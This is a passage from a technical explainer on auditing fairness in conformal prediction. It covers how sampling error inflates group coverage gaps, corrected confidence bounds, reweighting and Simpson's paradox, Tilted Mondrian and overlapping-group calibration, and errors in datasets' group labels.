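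By contrast, a gap as large as the 11.4 points under pooled calibration would occur in only about three audits in a thousand if coverage were equal, so the pooled sets almost certainly covered the age groups unequally. The size of the inequality is much less certain. For example, if coverage measured 94% for a Younger group and 82.6% for an Older group, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 20 points. The true gap is also likely to be somewhat below 11.4 points, because the audit selected the pair of groups with the largest measured gap.

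The bias grows with the number of groups. The next table gives the expected gap when all groups have equal size and 90% true coverage, again with test error only.

| Number of groups | 100 test cases in each group | 1,400 test cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 6.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 7.8 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 13.4 points |

FACET's expected gap is 4.2 points instead of the 3.3 in the table because its groups are unequal in size. An audit that divides people into 20 regions will usually show a larger gap than one that divides the same people into four age groups, even if neither attribute affects coverage.

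Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common measures of disparity, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity. They recommend the variance because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

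An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. *On the Burden*, by Gao and colleagues, reports FACET results where this matters. Under the pooled threshold, coverage for the four age groups ranged from 88.95% to 91.76%, with a variance of 1.4 squared percentage points. The average sampling variance for the test set of 4,122 images is about 1.9, so subtracting it gives a negative estimate, which by convention counts as zero. Equal coverage would produce a gap of about 2.7 points by chance, so the observed gap of 2.8 points is not evidence that the sets covered any age group worse than another.

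The bootstrap, a common way to obtain confidence intervals, does not solve the problem by itself. It resamples the observed data and recalculates the measure each time. Those data already contain sampling error, and resampling adds more, so the recalculated disparities are even larger. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal performance, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 datasets. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not help, but subtracting the variance from both the original sampling and the resampling gave intervals that contained zero at least 99% of the time.

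They then tested an income classifier on the Adult dataset, comparing how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The ordinary intervals indicated a disparity by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Small samples can also reverse the direction of a measured disparity. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained classifiers on Bias in Bios samples of different sizes and measured how often they recognised female and male surgeons. The gap was in the same direction in most samples, but in the opposite direction in some of those with 10,000 or 20,000 biographies. In the smallest samples, the classifier predicted "surgeon" for only 41 people in the test set.

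Test error affects set-size gaps less. Even if set sizes in the Older group had a standard deviation of two labels, their average over 91 images would have a standard error of only 0.21, far below the 3.16-label gap that Cresswell and colleagues found. Calibration error could matter more for these gaps, because the RAPS sets can lengthen abruptly as the threshold rises.

### How many cases reveal a disparity?

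Gao and colleagues studied how many calibration cases are needed to detect the coverage deviations that a pooled threshold causes on Bias in Bios. They kept the classifier and the 79,397 test biographies fixed. At each of ten sample sizes between 200 and 28,000, they drew 300 random calibration samples and computed a pooled threshold from each. They then calculated the root-mean-square deviation of women's and men's coverage from 90%.

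They approximated the true deviation with the value they got by computing the threshold from the test set itself. They counted the deviation as detectable once this value was at least as large as the standard deviation of the measured values across samples. This is lenient, since researchers usually want an effect about twice as large as its standard error.

| Nonconformity score | Stand-in for the true deviation | Smallest sample size that met the standard |
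|---|---|---|
| One minus the probability | 0.15 points | 7,000 |
| SAPS | 0.09 points | 15,000 |
| RAPS | 0.10 points | 15,000 |

The tested sample sizes go from 4,000 to 7,000 and then to 15,000, so the real crossing points may be lower. On the other hand, all the samples came from the same 31,764 biographies, so the large ones overlap heavily and their results look more stable than results from independent samples would.

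Smaller calibration samples made the measured deviation larger as well as noisier. Much of this increase has nothing to do with gender. With 200 calibration cases, pooled coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, 14 times the deviation that Gao and colleagues were trying to detect. If the threshold is too low, coverage falls below 90% for both women and men, so the root mean square deviation rises even though the gap between the genders hardly changes. An auditor who wants to know whether groups are treated differently should therefore compare them with each other as well as with the target.

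Small samples also exaggerated the difference between the separate thresholds that women and men would need, because each threshold has its own independent error.

Gao and colleagues give a rough formula for how the required number of calibration cases n depends on the disparity:

n ≳ K ln(K/ξ) / (m² σ²)

K is the number of groups, ξ is a small failure probability (0.05 in the paper), σ is the standard deviation of the groups' own thresholds, and m is the density of scores near the pooled threshold. The formula comes from comparing the error in each group's estimated threshold with σ. With n/K cases per group, the error in each group's estimated score distribution is about √(K ln(K/ξ)/n). Dividing this coverage error by m gives the threshold error, which must be smaller than σ for the groups' thresholds to be distinguishable.

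The product m × σ is roughly the coverage deviation, so detecting a disparity half as large takes about four times as many cases. The formula is useful only for such comparisons, because for the simple score it gives about 3.3 million cases, nearly 500 times the 7,000 that were enough in the experiment.

The experiment also ignores sampling error in the test set, which it treats as the truth. Under the simple score, the coverage gap between women and men was 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.21, so even 79,397 test biographies are too few to establish that the pooled sets covered women and men unequally. The calibration biographies show a gap in the same direction, so a small real gap is plausible. The audit would need about 86,000 test biographies of each gender for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

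The same difficulty affects their FACET result. By their standard, about 450 calibration images were enough to detect the deviation, but the deviation they treated as true is no larger than test error alone would produce.

### Why the rarest group so often looks worst

A simulation by Gao and colleagues helps to separate a real disadvantage from sampling error. It had four groups of unequal size, the smallest only 5% of people. They used 400 calibration cases in total but tested each group on 4,000. When all groups had the same score distribution, the smallest group deviated most in 9 to 13 of 40 runs, depending on the type of distribution. This is close to the 10 expected if each group were equally likely to deviate most. When they added the first step of difference between the groups, the count rose to between 30 and 40.

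Rarity alone did not make a group look badly covered when the groups had equal test samples, but real audits seldom have equal samples. With FACET's test sizes and equal true coverage, the Older group would show the largest deviation from 90% in about half of all audits, twice as often as if the four groups were the same size. Extreme coverage in the smallest group is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless the deviation is large compared with that group's sampling error.

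### Repeating the split

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the available data into calibration and test sets many times and averaging the measured coverage. This takes little computation, since the software can store every score once and reshuffle them. For a pooled threshold, averaging makes the result depend less on how any single split happens to fall. Using all 390 of FACET's Older images this way would reduce the standard error of their coverage from 3.1 points to about 1.5. More splits could not lower it much further, because they would reuse the same photographs.

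Under group-conditional calibration, an auditor learns almost nothing about the population from repeated splits. By the usual ranking argument, if no scores tie, average coverage over all possible splits is k/(n + 1) for every group, whatever the data. A different result points to a programming error, and Angelopoulos and Bates propose the check mainly to catch such errors.

### Confidence bounds for every group at once

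A 95% confidence interval is wrong one time in twenty, so an audit of 50 groups will probably contain a few intervals that miss the true value. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. For FACET's four age groups at about 90% coverage, the corrected margins for test error are about 2.8 percentage points for the Middle group and 7.9 for the Older group.

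Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed bounds that also work for large collections of overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. The auditor needs labelled cases that played no part in training or calibration. For lower bounds on coverage, the procedure is:

1. Measure coverage in every group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and measure coverage again. The change in each group's coverage imitates its sampling error.
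3. Scale the changes by group size, so that small groups get wider margins, and record the largest upward change in any group.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest change stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Convert that value into a margin for each group and subtract it from the group's measured coverage.

In large samples, all the lower bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. Cherian and Candès tested the method on prediction intervals with a 90% coverage target, using 4,000 simulated cases with one feature that ranged from 0 to 5. They treated 1,275 overlapping ranges of this feature as groups. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

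The method is less reliable with little data. Bounds designed to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 81.5% of trials with 100 cases and 91% with 1,600. They were also cautious, confirming only 5.5% of the ranges whose true coverage exceeded 90% with 1,600 cases. Since conformal prediction aims for 90% coverage and not more, an auditor would do better to choose a lower threshold in advance, such as 85%, and check which groups are demonstrably above it.

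Cherian and Candès treat the search for badly served groups as a separate task with a looser standard, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. Their flagging method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, for example to 10%. An unflagged group may just have too few cases, so the absence of a flag does not certify fair treatment. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a faster method for both certification and flagging that avoids the repeated resampling.

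### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

A developer can also allow for calibration error before deployment. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, reviews guarantees that hold for most individual calibration sets instead of on average over them. The simplest, due to Vovk, says that for any margin γ:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − γ, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²)

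With the 299 older people in FACET and 95% confidence, γ is 7.1 points, so coverage is at least 82.9%. A refinement in Duchi's paper raises this lower bound to 84.2% by using the fact that proportions near 90% vary less than those near 50%. The Beta distribution gives a still higher bound of about 87.0%.

The looser arguments are useful because they extend to cases for which no exact distribution is available. Duchi considers thresholds that depend on a person's features through d adjustable quantities, which allows for overlapping groups. With high probability, coverage falls short of the target in any group by at most a constant times:

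√( α(1 − α) × d ln n / (n × group's share of the population) )

The denominator is the expected number of calibration cases in the group, so the protection is again weakest for small groups.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to choose a more cautious threshold, the lowest one that reaches the target coverage with a chosen probability. To give older people at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the method would use the 278th smallest of their 299 scores instead of the 270th, which would raise their average coverage to 92.7%. For the 2,144 people in Middle, the same rule gives an average of only 91.0%. Both groups would then have the same assurance of reaching 90%, but the smaller group would have higher average coverage and need larger sets to get it, which can widen the set-size gap.

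### Reporting group sizes

These calculations are possible only if the audit reports how many calibration and test cases each group had. Cresswell and colleagues publish both counts for every group, so others can check whether chance could explain their coverage gaps. A coverage gap and the total size of the test set are not enough, because a test set of 1,400 images can include only 91 of the group in question.

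Leaving out small groups would make the remaining figures more stable, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise their members. It is better to report such a group with a wide interval, which also shows where the auditor needs more data.

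## How group averages mislead and how smaller subgroups can be protected

A group can have thousands of test cases and still have a misleading average, because the average depends on how many of its members are easy to classify. Here are average set sizes for two invented groups in two occupations:

| | Easy occupation | Hard occupation | Share in the easy occupation | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
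| Group a | 1.3 | 3.1 | 80% | 1.66 |
| Group b | 1.2 | 3.0 | 20% | 2.64 |

In a version of Simpson's paradox, group a gets larger sets in both occupations, but its overall average is almost one label smaller because most of its members work in the easy occupation.

In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) split such a gap into two parts. Write V for average set size, z for an occupation or other stratum, and π_a(z) for the share of group a in stratum z. Then:

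V_a − V_b = Σ_z π_a(z) × (V_{a,z} − V_{b,z}) + Σ_z (π_a(z) − π_b(z)) × V_{b,z}

The first sum averages the gaps within occupations, using group a's mix of occupations as weights. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10 labels. The second sum, the effect of composition, is 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 3.0 = −1.08 labels. Together they give the overall gap of −0.98 labels.

An auditor who saw only the averages might try to close the gap by adding about one label to group a's sets, which are already the longer ones in both occupations.

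Gao and colleagues count a reversal whenever the overall gap and the gap within a stratum have opposite signs. A reversal between two tiny gaps hardly matters, so they also multiply the sizes of the two gaps to get the reversal's conflict strength. Each occupation in the example has a conflict strength of 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, well above the 0.020 they treat as high.

### Propensity standardization

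To find out how much a set-size gap depends on composition, Gao and colleagues average the same prediction sets over a different population, in which both groups have a similar mix of cases. A propensity is the probability that a person belongs to group a, given some of their characteristics. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Summarise its output for each person in a profile, H. For the ten occupations in Bias in Bios, the profile has 37 numbers, which record the three most probable occupations, their probabilities and how far apart those are. It leaves out the person's gender, true occupation and set size.
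3. On separate data, train a second model to estimate e(H), the probability that someone with profile H belongs to group a.
4. Calibrate and build the prediction sets as usual.
5. Give each test case in group a the weight 1 − e(H), and each one in group b the weight e(H).
6. Calculate the weighted average set size for each group, overall and within each stratum, and compare the signs of the gaps again.

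The weights make every profile equally common in both groups. Suppose 90 of the 100 people with a given profile are women. Each woman gets a weight of 0.1 and each man 0.9, so each gender contributes a total of 9. If 50 women and 50 men share a profile, each person gets a weight of 0.5 and each gender contributes 25.

The standardized population therefore consists mostly of people whose profiles are common in both groups. It does not match the population of job applicants, or any other population a recruiter will meet. A more familiar method divides by the propensity instead, which keeps the overall mix of profiles. But each of the ten men in the example would then count ten times, and a few unusual people could determine the result.

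If the two groups in the invented example were equally large and occupation were the profile, half of each weighted group would be in the easy occupation. Prediction sets would then average 2.20 labels for group a and 2.10 for group b, the same 0.10 gap as within each occupation.

Gao and colleagues applied the method to biographies, to Folktables census records and to the American Time Use Survey, where the classifier predicts which of ten activities a person was doing. The income task compares White and Black people, and the others compare women and men. These are results with the simple score:

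| Task | Strata | Reversals | Total conflict strength | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Occupation | 20 → 2 | 0.101 → 0.006 | 83% |
| Time use | Employment status | 36 → 10 | 0.464 → 0.003 | 98% |
| Folktables occupation, 2014 | Education | 182 → 114 | 9.378 → 0.092 | 67% |
| Folktables income, 2017 | Education | 182 → 202 | 2.675 → 0.144 | 95% |

The last column shows how much the weighting reduces precision. An effective sample of 83% means the weighted averages are about as precise as unweighted averages from 83% of the test cases. If the profile revealed everyone's gender perfectly, all the weights would be zero and no comparison would be possible.

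The reversal counts look more dramatic than they are, because each stratum can count once at every coverage target. Folktables has 91 targets, so two education levels that reversed at all of them would produce 182 reversals. The time-use data with the APS score had 72 reversals before standardization, one for every combination of 24 targets and three employment categories. At every target, the overall gap between women and men therefore pointed the opposite way from the gap within each category, as in the invented example.

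On the 2017 income task, the number of reversals rose while conflict strength fell by 95%. Once a gap is close to zero, small errors can change its sign, so the count becomes mostly noise. When Gao and colleagues randomly divided the data 50 times, reversals on this task rose in 16 divisions and fell in 33. Conflict strength is more stable, and it fell in 899 of 900 such comparisons across all tasks and scores.

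Part of this fall, however, follows from the design. With the simple score and one threshold for everyone, a person's set size depends only on the classifier's probabilities. The Folktables profile records the three largest of these, so two people with the same profile get sets of almost the same size. Giving both groups the same mix of profiles therefore brings their average set sizes closer, whatever their education. The fall in conflict strength shows that the classifier is more confident about one group than the other, but not that education is the reason.

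Gao and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and make no causal claims. The standardized gap is an average over a reweighted population, not an estimate of how set sizes would change if women entered different occupations or if the same person had a different gender. A causal estimate would require, at the least, that no unrecorded factor influence both a person's group and their set size. It would also have to account for the profile coming from the classifier. If the classifier's predictions for women are uncertain because its training data included too few of their biographies, standardization compares those women with men whose predictions are equally uncertain, so the result does not show the disadvantage.

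### When adjusting for occupation hides unfairness

Comparing women and men within each occupation has a similar problem, because people do not end up in occupations at random. If employers have kept members of group b out of the easy occupation, the group's larger sets are partly a result of that discrimination, and an audit that adjusts for occupation hides this effect. Group b's sets still average 2.64 labels, and its members' applications still go to more departments.

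Gao and colleagues note that what a raw gap means for fairness depends on whether the observed mix of occupations is the right population to compare. The right population depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether the software treats a female surgeon like a male surgeon should compare people within the occupation. An auditor who wants to know which group gets longer prediction sets overall should use the raw averages. Gao and colleagues report both the within-occupation comparison and the raw averages.

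The remedy also depends on this distinction. The composition effect in the invented example comes from the hard occupation, so separate thresholds for the two groups would not address its cause. A better classifier for that occupation would help group b most. If it shortened every set in that occupation by one label, group b's average set size would fall by 0.8 and group a's by 0.2, cutting the overall gap from 0.98 to 0.38.

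Comparisons within an occupation can also mislead. If women had to be exceptional to become surgeons, female surgeons might have more distinctive biographies than male surgeons and be easier to classify. The two groups could then have prediction sets of equal size even if the classifier works less well for women with ordinary careers. The same concern applies to comparisons within an education level, because education may reflect unequal schooling.

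### Tilted Mondrian calibration

Standardization does not change the prediction sets. To reduce gaps within strata, Gao and colleagues adjust the nonconformity scores, a method they call Tilted Mondrian. On Bias in Bios, calibrating by gender left a 16.1-point coverage gap among surgeons. In a test with all 28 occupations, the sets contained the true label for 89.8% of women who worked as models but only 41.1% of men who did.

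One solution is to set a separate threshold for each combination of gender and occupation (a cell). This guarantees coverage in each cell, but the thresholds are noisy when cells are small. Tilted Mondrian instead keeps one calibrated threshold per gender.

1. Divide the held-out data into three parts, for choosing the adjustments (the tilt data), for calibration and for testing.
2. On the tilt data, calibrate by gender and measure coverage in every cell. In each occupation, note which gender has higher coverage.
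3. Try out pairs of adjustments for each occupation. One raises the occupation's score for the gender with higher coverage, and the other lowers it for the gender with lower coverage.
4. For each attempt, reset the two thresholds so that overall coverage for women and for men stays the same on the tilt data.
5. Discard the attempt if coverage falls by more than one percentage point in a cell that was ahead, falls at all in a cell that was behind, or if the gap widens in any occupation.
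6. From the remaining attempts, choose the one with the smallest worst gap. Fix its adjustments, then calibrate by gender on the calibration data.

Suppose the women's threshold is 0.80 and the method lowers their "surgeon" scores by 0.05. A woman whose biography scored 0.83 for surgeon now scores 0.78, so the label enters her set. The software does not need to know her true occupation, because the adjustment depends on the candidate label. When the strata are education levels, the method shifts all of a person's scores by the same amount.

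The method keeps the 90% guarantee for each gender, but it gives no guarantee for female surgeons. The guarantee for each gender holds because the adjustments come from separate data. The adjusted score is therefore an ordinary nonconformity score, and the usual ranking argument applies within each gender.

Lowering a cell's scores by 0.05 has the same effect as raising its threshold by 0.05. Tilted Mondrian therefore sets different thresholds for different cells, but it uses the tilt data to set the differences and limits the harm they can do. Small cells still cause error because their coverage on the tilt data determines the adjustments.

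### A limit on the improvement

Women's overall coverage is fixed, so any gain for female surgeons has to come from women in other occupations. Gao and colleagues turn this into a bound on the largest possible reduction:

largest reduction ≤ max_z min{ d_z, ε × (1 + A_z / π_z) }

Here d_z is the original coverage gap in stratum z, and ε is the permitted loss, which is one percentage point in the experiments. For the group with lower coverage in z, π_z is the share of its members in that stratum, and A_z is the share in strata where it has the higher coverage.

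Suppose that surgeons make up 5% of women, and that 60% of women work in occupations where women have higher coverage than men. Lowering coverage by one point for that 60% reduces women's overall coverage by 0.6 points. Raising coverage for female surgeons by 12 points would offset this reduction. Coverage for male surgeons can also fall by one point, so the gap among surgeons can shrink by at most 13 points.

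The same permitted loss allows a much smaller improvement for a large stratum. If half of women worked in the disadvantaged occupation and 20% in occupations where women were ahead, the limit would be 1.4 points. The bound applies to any method under the same restrictions.

In 11 of 16 combinations of task and score, the bound equaled the original gap and so was uninformative, since no gap can be reduced by more than its own size. The bound was informative for the Folktables occupation task with APS, where it was 3.9 points and the method reduced the gap by 2.1 points on the tilt data. Permitting losses of five points raised the bound to 9.6 points and the reduction to 4.8.

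### Results within occupations and other strata

With the simple score, the worst gender coverage gap within an occupation on Bias in Bios fell from 16.1 to 9.0 percentage points. The table also covers the other tasks and shows how often the worst gap narrowed across Gao and colleagues' 20 random splits of the data.

| Task | Worst gap before | Worst gap after | Change in average size | Better, same, worse |
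|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 16.1 points | 9.0 points | +0.012 | 20, 0, 0 |
| Folktables occupation | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | +0.007 | 20, 0, 0 |
| Folktables income | 3.3 points | 2.4 points | +0.001 | 10, 1, 9 |
| Time use | 1.0 points | 1.3 points | 0.000 | 2, 10, 8 |

The first two improvements are reliable and make the sets only slightly larger. The improvement on the income task looks like luck, because the worst gap grew almost as often as it shrank. On the time-use task, the gap grew slightly, from 0.010 to 0.013. The original gap was so small that the adjustments probably fit sampling error in the tilt data that was not present in the test data. A developer could avoid this by adjusting only when a gap clearly exceeds its sampling error.

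How much the sets must grow to narrow the gap depends heavily on the choice of score. Over the 20 divisions of Bias in Bios, the APS version lengthened the average set by 0.30 labels and reduced the worst gap by only 0.3 points. The RAPS version added 0.48 labels and reduced the gap by 0.7 points. The gaps under these two scores were only about four points to begin with, so there was less room to reduce them.

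Even the clearest single example reflects a good deal of chance. In the test with 28 occupations, the adjustment reduced the coverage gap among paralegals from 21.3 to 0.9 points, but on the tilt data it had reduced the gap only from 25.0 to 14.4. The published percentages are consistent with 66 male paralegals in the tilt data, which would mean about 26 in the test data, few enough for chance to explain the difference between the two results.

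Gao and colleagues also compared Tilted Mondrian with calibrating separately in every cell. Relative to calibration by group, separate calibration lowered coverage by more than one point in at least one of the better-covered cells in 289 of 320 trials. Tilted Mondrian did so in 103. Most of the losses under separate calibration are not a defect, because it is supposed to lower coverage in cells above 90%. The stronger argument for Tilted Mondrian is that its set sizes varied less from person to person in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and score.

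The method can instead adjust scores to bring the average set sizes in each stratum closer together. On the Folktables occupation task, this reduced the worst size gap from 0.180 to 0.142 labels with almost no change in overall coverage. On Bias in Bios with APS, the gap fell from 1.27 to 0.51 labels on average, but coverage in the most affected cell changed by an average of 18.8 points. Equal coverage and equal set size therefore conflict again at the level of occupations, even when both genders keep their 90% coverage.

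### Subgroups that overlap

Tilted Mondrian handles two groups and requires strata that do not overlap. But an applicant can be a woman, over 65 and from a rural region, and a developer may want a guarantee for each of these groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an early solution that gives anyone in several groups the most cautious of the sets they would get in each. According to *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025), earlier work of this kind needs a lot of computation and tends to produce overly large sets.

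Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the separate thresholds with a function of the person's features. In the case of overlapping groups, this can be a sum:

threshold(x) = β_0 + Σ_g β_g × 1{x belongs to group g}

If the baseline threshold β_0 is 0.80 and the method adds 0.05 for women and 0.07 for people over 65, a woman over 65 has a threshold of 0.92. With two sexes, five age bands and four regions, the function has nine adjustable numbers, whereas calibrating every combination separately would require 40 thresholds.

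Quantile regression fits these numbers by minimising a total penalty. For 90% coverage, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which a true label's score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below. Slightly raising the number for women reduces the total by 0.9 per unit of increase for every woman whose score is above her threshold and adds 0.1 per unit for every woman whose score is below. These changes balance when 10% of women have scores above their thresholds, so 90% of women are covered. The same holds for every other group in the sum.

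That argument applies to the calibration cases. To extend it to a new person, the method adds them to the data with each candidate label in turn, refits the function and keeps the label if its score is within the fitted threshold. This guarantees coverage for every listed group, even with a finite sample. The guarantee also holds under certain changes in the population. For example, if next year's applicants include twice as many people over 65 but the groups are otherwise the same, average coverage stays at 90%.

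Women over 65 in one region still have no guarantee unless the developer lists them as a group. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) makes the same point about changes in the population, which the developer has to anticipate when choosing the function. The method also produces larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports sets "significantly larger than optimal" in its experiments and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee.

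The open-source package MAPIE implements the method, and MAPIE's *Group-conditional prediction sets* demonstrates it for classifiers with user-defined groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends the method to groups that depend on both features and true labels, so female surgeons can be a group with its own guarantee. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend it in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* by using the sensitive attribute during calibration without needing it for a new person. In effect, they search for the rule that minimizes the squared difference between a group's coverage and the target, averaged over the population. They prove bounds on this average error but do not prove an exact guarantee for each group.

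### Selecting the group for each person

A developer may not know which groups need protection. For each new person, Zhou and Sesia's method automatically looks for a group that does, using a list of attributes such as age, sex and region.

1. Assume that the person's true label is y, and add them to the calibration data with that label.
2. Leave out each case in turn, build its prediction set from the others and record whether the set misses its label.
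3. For each attribute, find the group with the highest rate of misses. Select the attribute whose worst group has the highest rate, but only if a statistical test indicates that this rate exceeds the permitted 10%.
4. Calibrate on the people who share the new person's value of that attribute. If the method selected no attribute, use everyone.
5. Repeat this for every possible label y. The final set contains every label in any of the resulting sets, together with those in the ordinary pooled set.

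The method must combine the sets because it selects groups and calibrates on the same data. When y is the true label, the selection treats the new person exactly like the calibration cases, so the ranking argument still holds. The true label is unknown, but the combined set always includes the set built for it. This guarantees at least 90% coverage among people who share the new person's value of the selected attribute.

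Zhou and Sesia tested this on the Nursery data. They first added noise to the labels of families in one category of parental occupation and removed 90% of those families. The table gives results with 500 training cases, 500 calibration cases and four possible labels.

| Calibration | Coverage, affected families | Average size, affected families | Average size, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 39.9% | 1.56 | 1.38 |
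| Selected attribute | 90.6% | 3.51 | 1.49 |
| Each attribute separately, sets combined | 92.8% | 3.59 | 1.66 |
| Every combination of attributes | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Selecting an attribute added only 0.11 labels to the average set and raised coverage for the affected families by about 51 percentage points. But these families' sets contained an average of 3.5 of the four labels, which reflected the uncertainty but was of little use for ranking an application. The noise had made their labels hard to predict, and calibration cannot make them easier to predict.

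The guarantee does not protect a group that the method fails to select. In a simulated diagnosis task with 100 calibration cases, the method reached 83.2% coverage for the disadvantaged tenth of patients, compared with 72.9% under pooled calibration. With so little data, the test often found no convincing evidence of a problem. A version that always selects an attribute reached 95.0%, but its prediction sets for these patients contained an average of 4.9 of the six possible diagnoses instead of 3.7.

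### Learning the group from data

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a disadvantaged subgroup. Suppose coverage is 80% for white women and Black men, and 100% for white men and Black women. If the four groups are equally large, coverage is 90% for each race and each gender.

*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* uses a neural network to find such combinations. The network compresses each person's features into a short code, then uses the code to estimate the probability that the person belongs to a badly covered group. Training searches for the group with the lowest coverage, subject to a minimum size so that it doesn't select just a few unlucky cases. A second part of the network reconstructs the features from the code, which helps users see what the group's members have in common. The method then draws between 20 and 100 random versions of the group,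 calibrates on each and combines the resulting sets with the pooled set.

The researchers compared it with the method of Gibbs and colleagues and with a version of the selection method that chooses two attributes. In each experiment, they made the labels of one hidden subgroup harder to predict. In the first simulation, this subgroup follows the same pattern as the example above. In the second, it covers four of the eight combinations of age and gender. In ACSIncome, it consists of men aged 17 to 26 and women aged 47 to 56.

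| Data | Method | Coverage, hidden subgroup | Coverage, everyone | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation, 6 labels | Gibbs and colleagues | 81.9% | 89.9% | 2.53 |
| First simulation, 6 labels | Learned group | 90.4% | 94.4% | 2.76 |
| Second simulation, 6 labels | Two selected attributes | 84.9% | 92.6% | 2.68 |
| Second simulation, 6 labels | Learned group | 90.1% | 94.2% | 2.74 |
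| ACSIncome, 4 brackets | Two selected attributes | 83.9% | 91.8% | 3.17 |
| ACSIncome, 4 brackets | Learned group | 89.8% | 93.6% | 3.31 |

The learned groups brought coverage in the hidden subgroup to about 90% every time and added between 0.06 and 0.23 labels per person. The guarantee that Gibbs and colleagues prove applies only to the groups or functions that the developer specifies, so the first comparison does not contradict it.

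The formal guarantee for learned groups is less secure than these results suggest. The proof applies Zhou and Sesia's theorem to the learned group, but that theorem requires repeating the selection with the new person included under every possible label. The published algorithm instead trains the network once, without the new person. The calibration cases therefore influence the choice of group but the new person does not, so the usual ranking argument does not apply directly.

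The improvement could also have a simpler explanation. As printed, the algorithm combines the sets for every new person, whether or not they belong to the learned group. If all the sets use the same score, combining them is the same as using the highest of their thresholds. Everyone would then get the same, more cautious threshold, much as they would under pooled calibration with a target of about 94%. That would raise coverage in the hidden subgroup without identifying its members. The published comparison omits pooled calibration at a higher target, which is needed to show that learning the group adds anything.

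## Errors in group and occupation labels

If group or occupation labels are wrong, an audit can give a wrong estimate of how well the prediction sets work for women or older people. Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

### How the datasets got their labels

FACET's group labels describe how people look to an annotator. Gustafson and colleagues trained annotators in several countries and let them mark an attribute as impossible to determine. Age is unknown for 21% of people, gender presentation for 11% and skin tone for 37%. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, but only one judged age, so the published labels can't be used to measure how often two annotators would disagree about whether someone is over 65. Apparent age may be the right attribute for studying an image classifier, whose input also shows only appearance, but it is a weaker substitute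 for the dates of birth in a hospital's records.

The occupation labels had more checks. Annotators could add a second label when a person's occupation was ambiguous, such as someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse. The three skin-tone annotators also reviewed the occupation label, and if any of them objected, the image went back for relabelling. Cresswell and colleagues then kept only images with one occupation label, which removed many of the ambiguous cases that a real system would face.

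*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) labeled its biographies automatically. The software searched web pages for lines that start with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. The job title became the label, and the rest of the biography became the text to classify. Someone with two occupations therefore gets only one label. If a surgeon's biography begins "is a professor", a prediction set that contains "surgeon" but not "professor" counts as a miss.

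The software removed duplicates by comparing names and occupations instead of whole texts. This may be why the nurse class still had hundreds of near-identical biographies when Cresswell and colleagues dropped it. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns. They call it "likely" self-identified because people often write their own biographies in the third person, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure who wrote each text and that a binary label erases people who are neither women nor men.

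*MultiContrievers* (2024) reports that a hand check of 20 random biographies found no label errors. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because even if 14% of them were wrong, about one check in twenty would find no errors.

According to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), ACSIncome uses survey answers that respondents gave about themselves, and the Census Bureau estimated some missing values. The dataset has nine race codes, which researchers combine in different ways. Liu and colleagues used five groups, one of which merges five codes, including Native Hawaiians and several categories of American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) keeps only the four largest groups, and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) compares White people with everyone else.

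Merging groups can hide a gap even if every answer is correct. Suppose coverage is 91% for White people, 84% for Black people and 94% for Asian people. If an auditor merges the last two groups and they are equally large, their combined coverage is 89%, and the largest gap between groups shrinks from 10 points to 2. Keeping tiny groups separate also has a drawback. The dataset's creators warn that testing on a few members of a group may give only "the illusion of 'checking a box' for fairness".

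### When wrong group labels hide a gap

Suppose two equally large groups have coverage of 95% and 85%, and the data swap the group labels of a random 10% of each. The first recorded group is then 90% true members and 10% members of the other group, so its measured coverage is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94%

By the same calculation, the second group's measured coverage is 86%, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 8. In general, if a share u of the first recorded group and a share v of the second really belong to the other group:

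measured gap = (1 − u − v) × true gap

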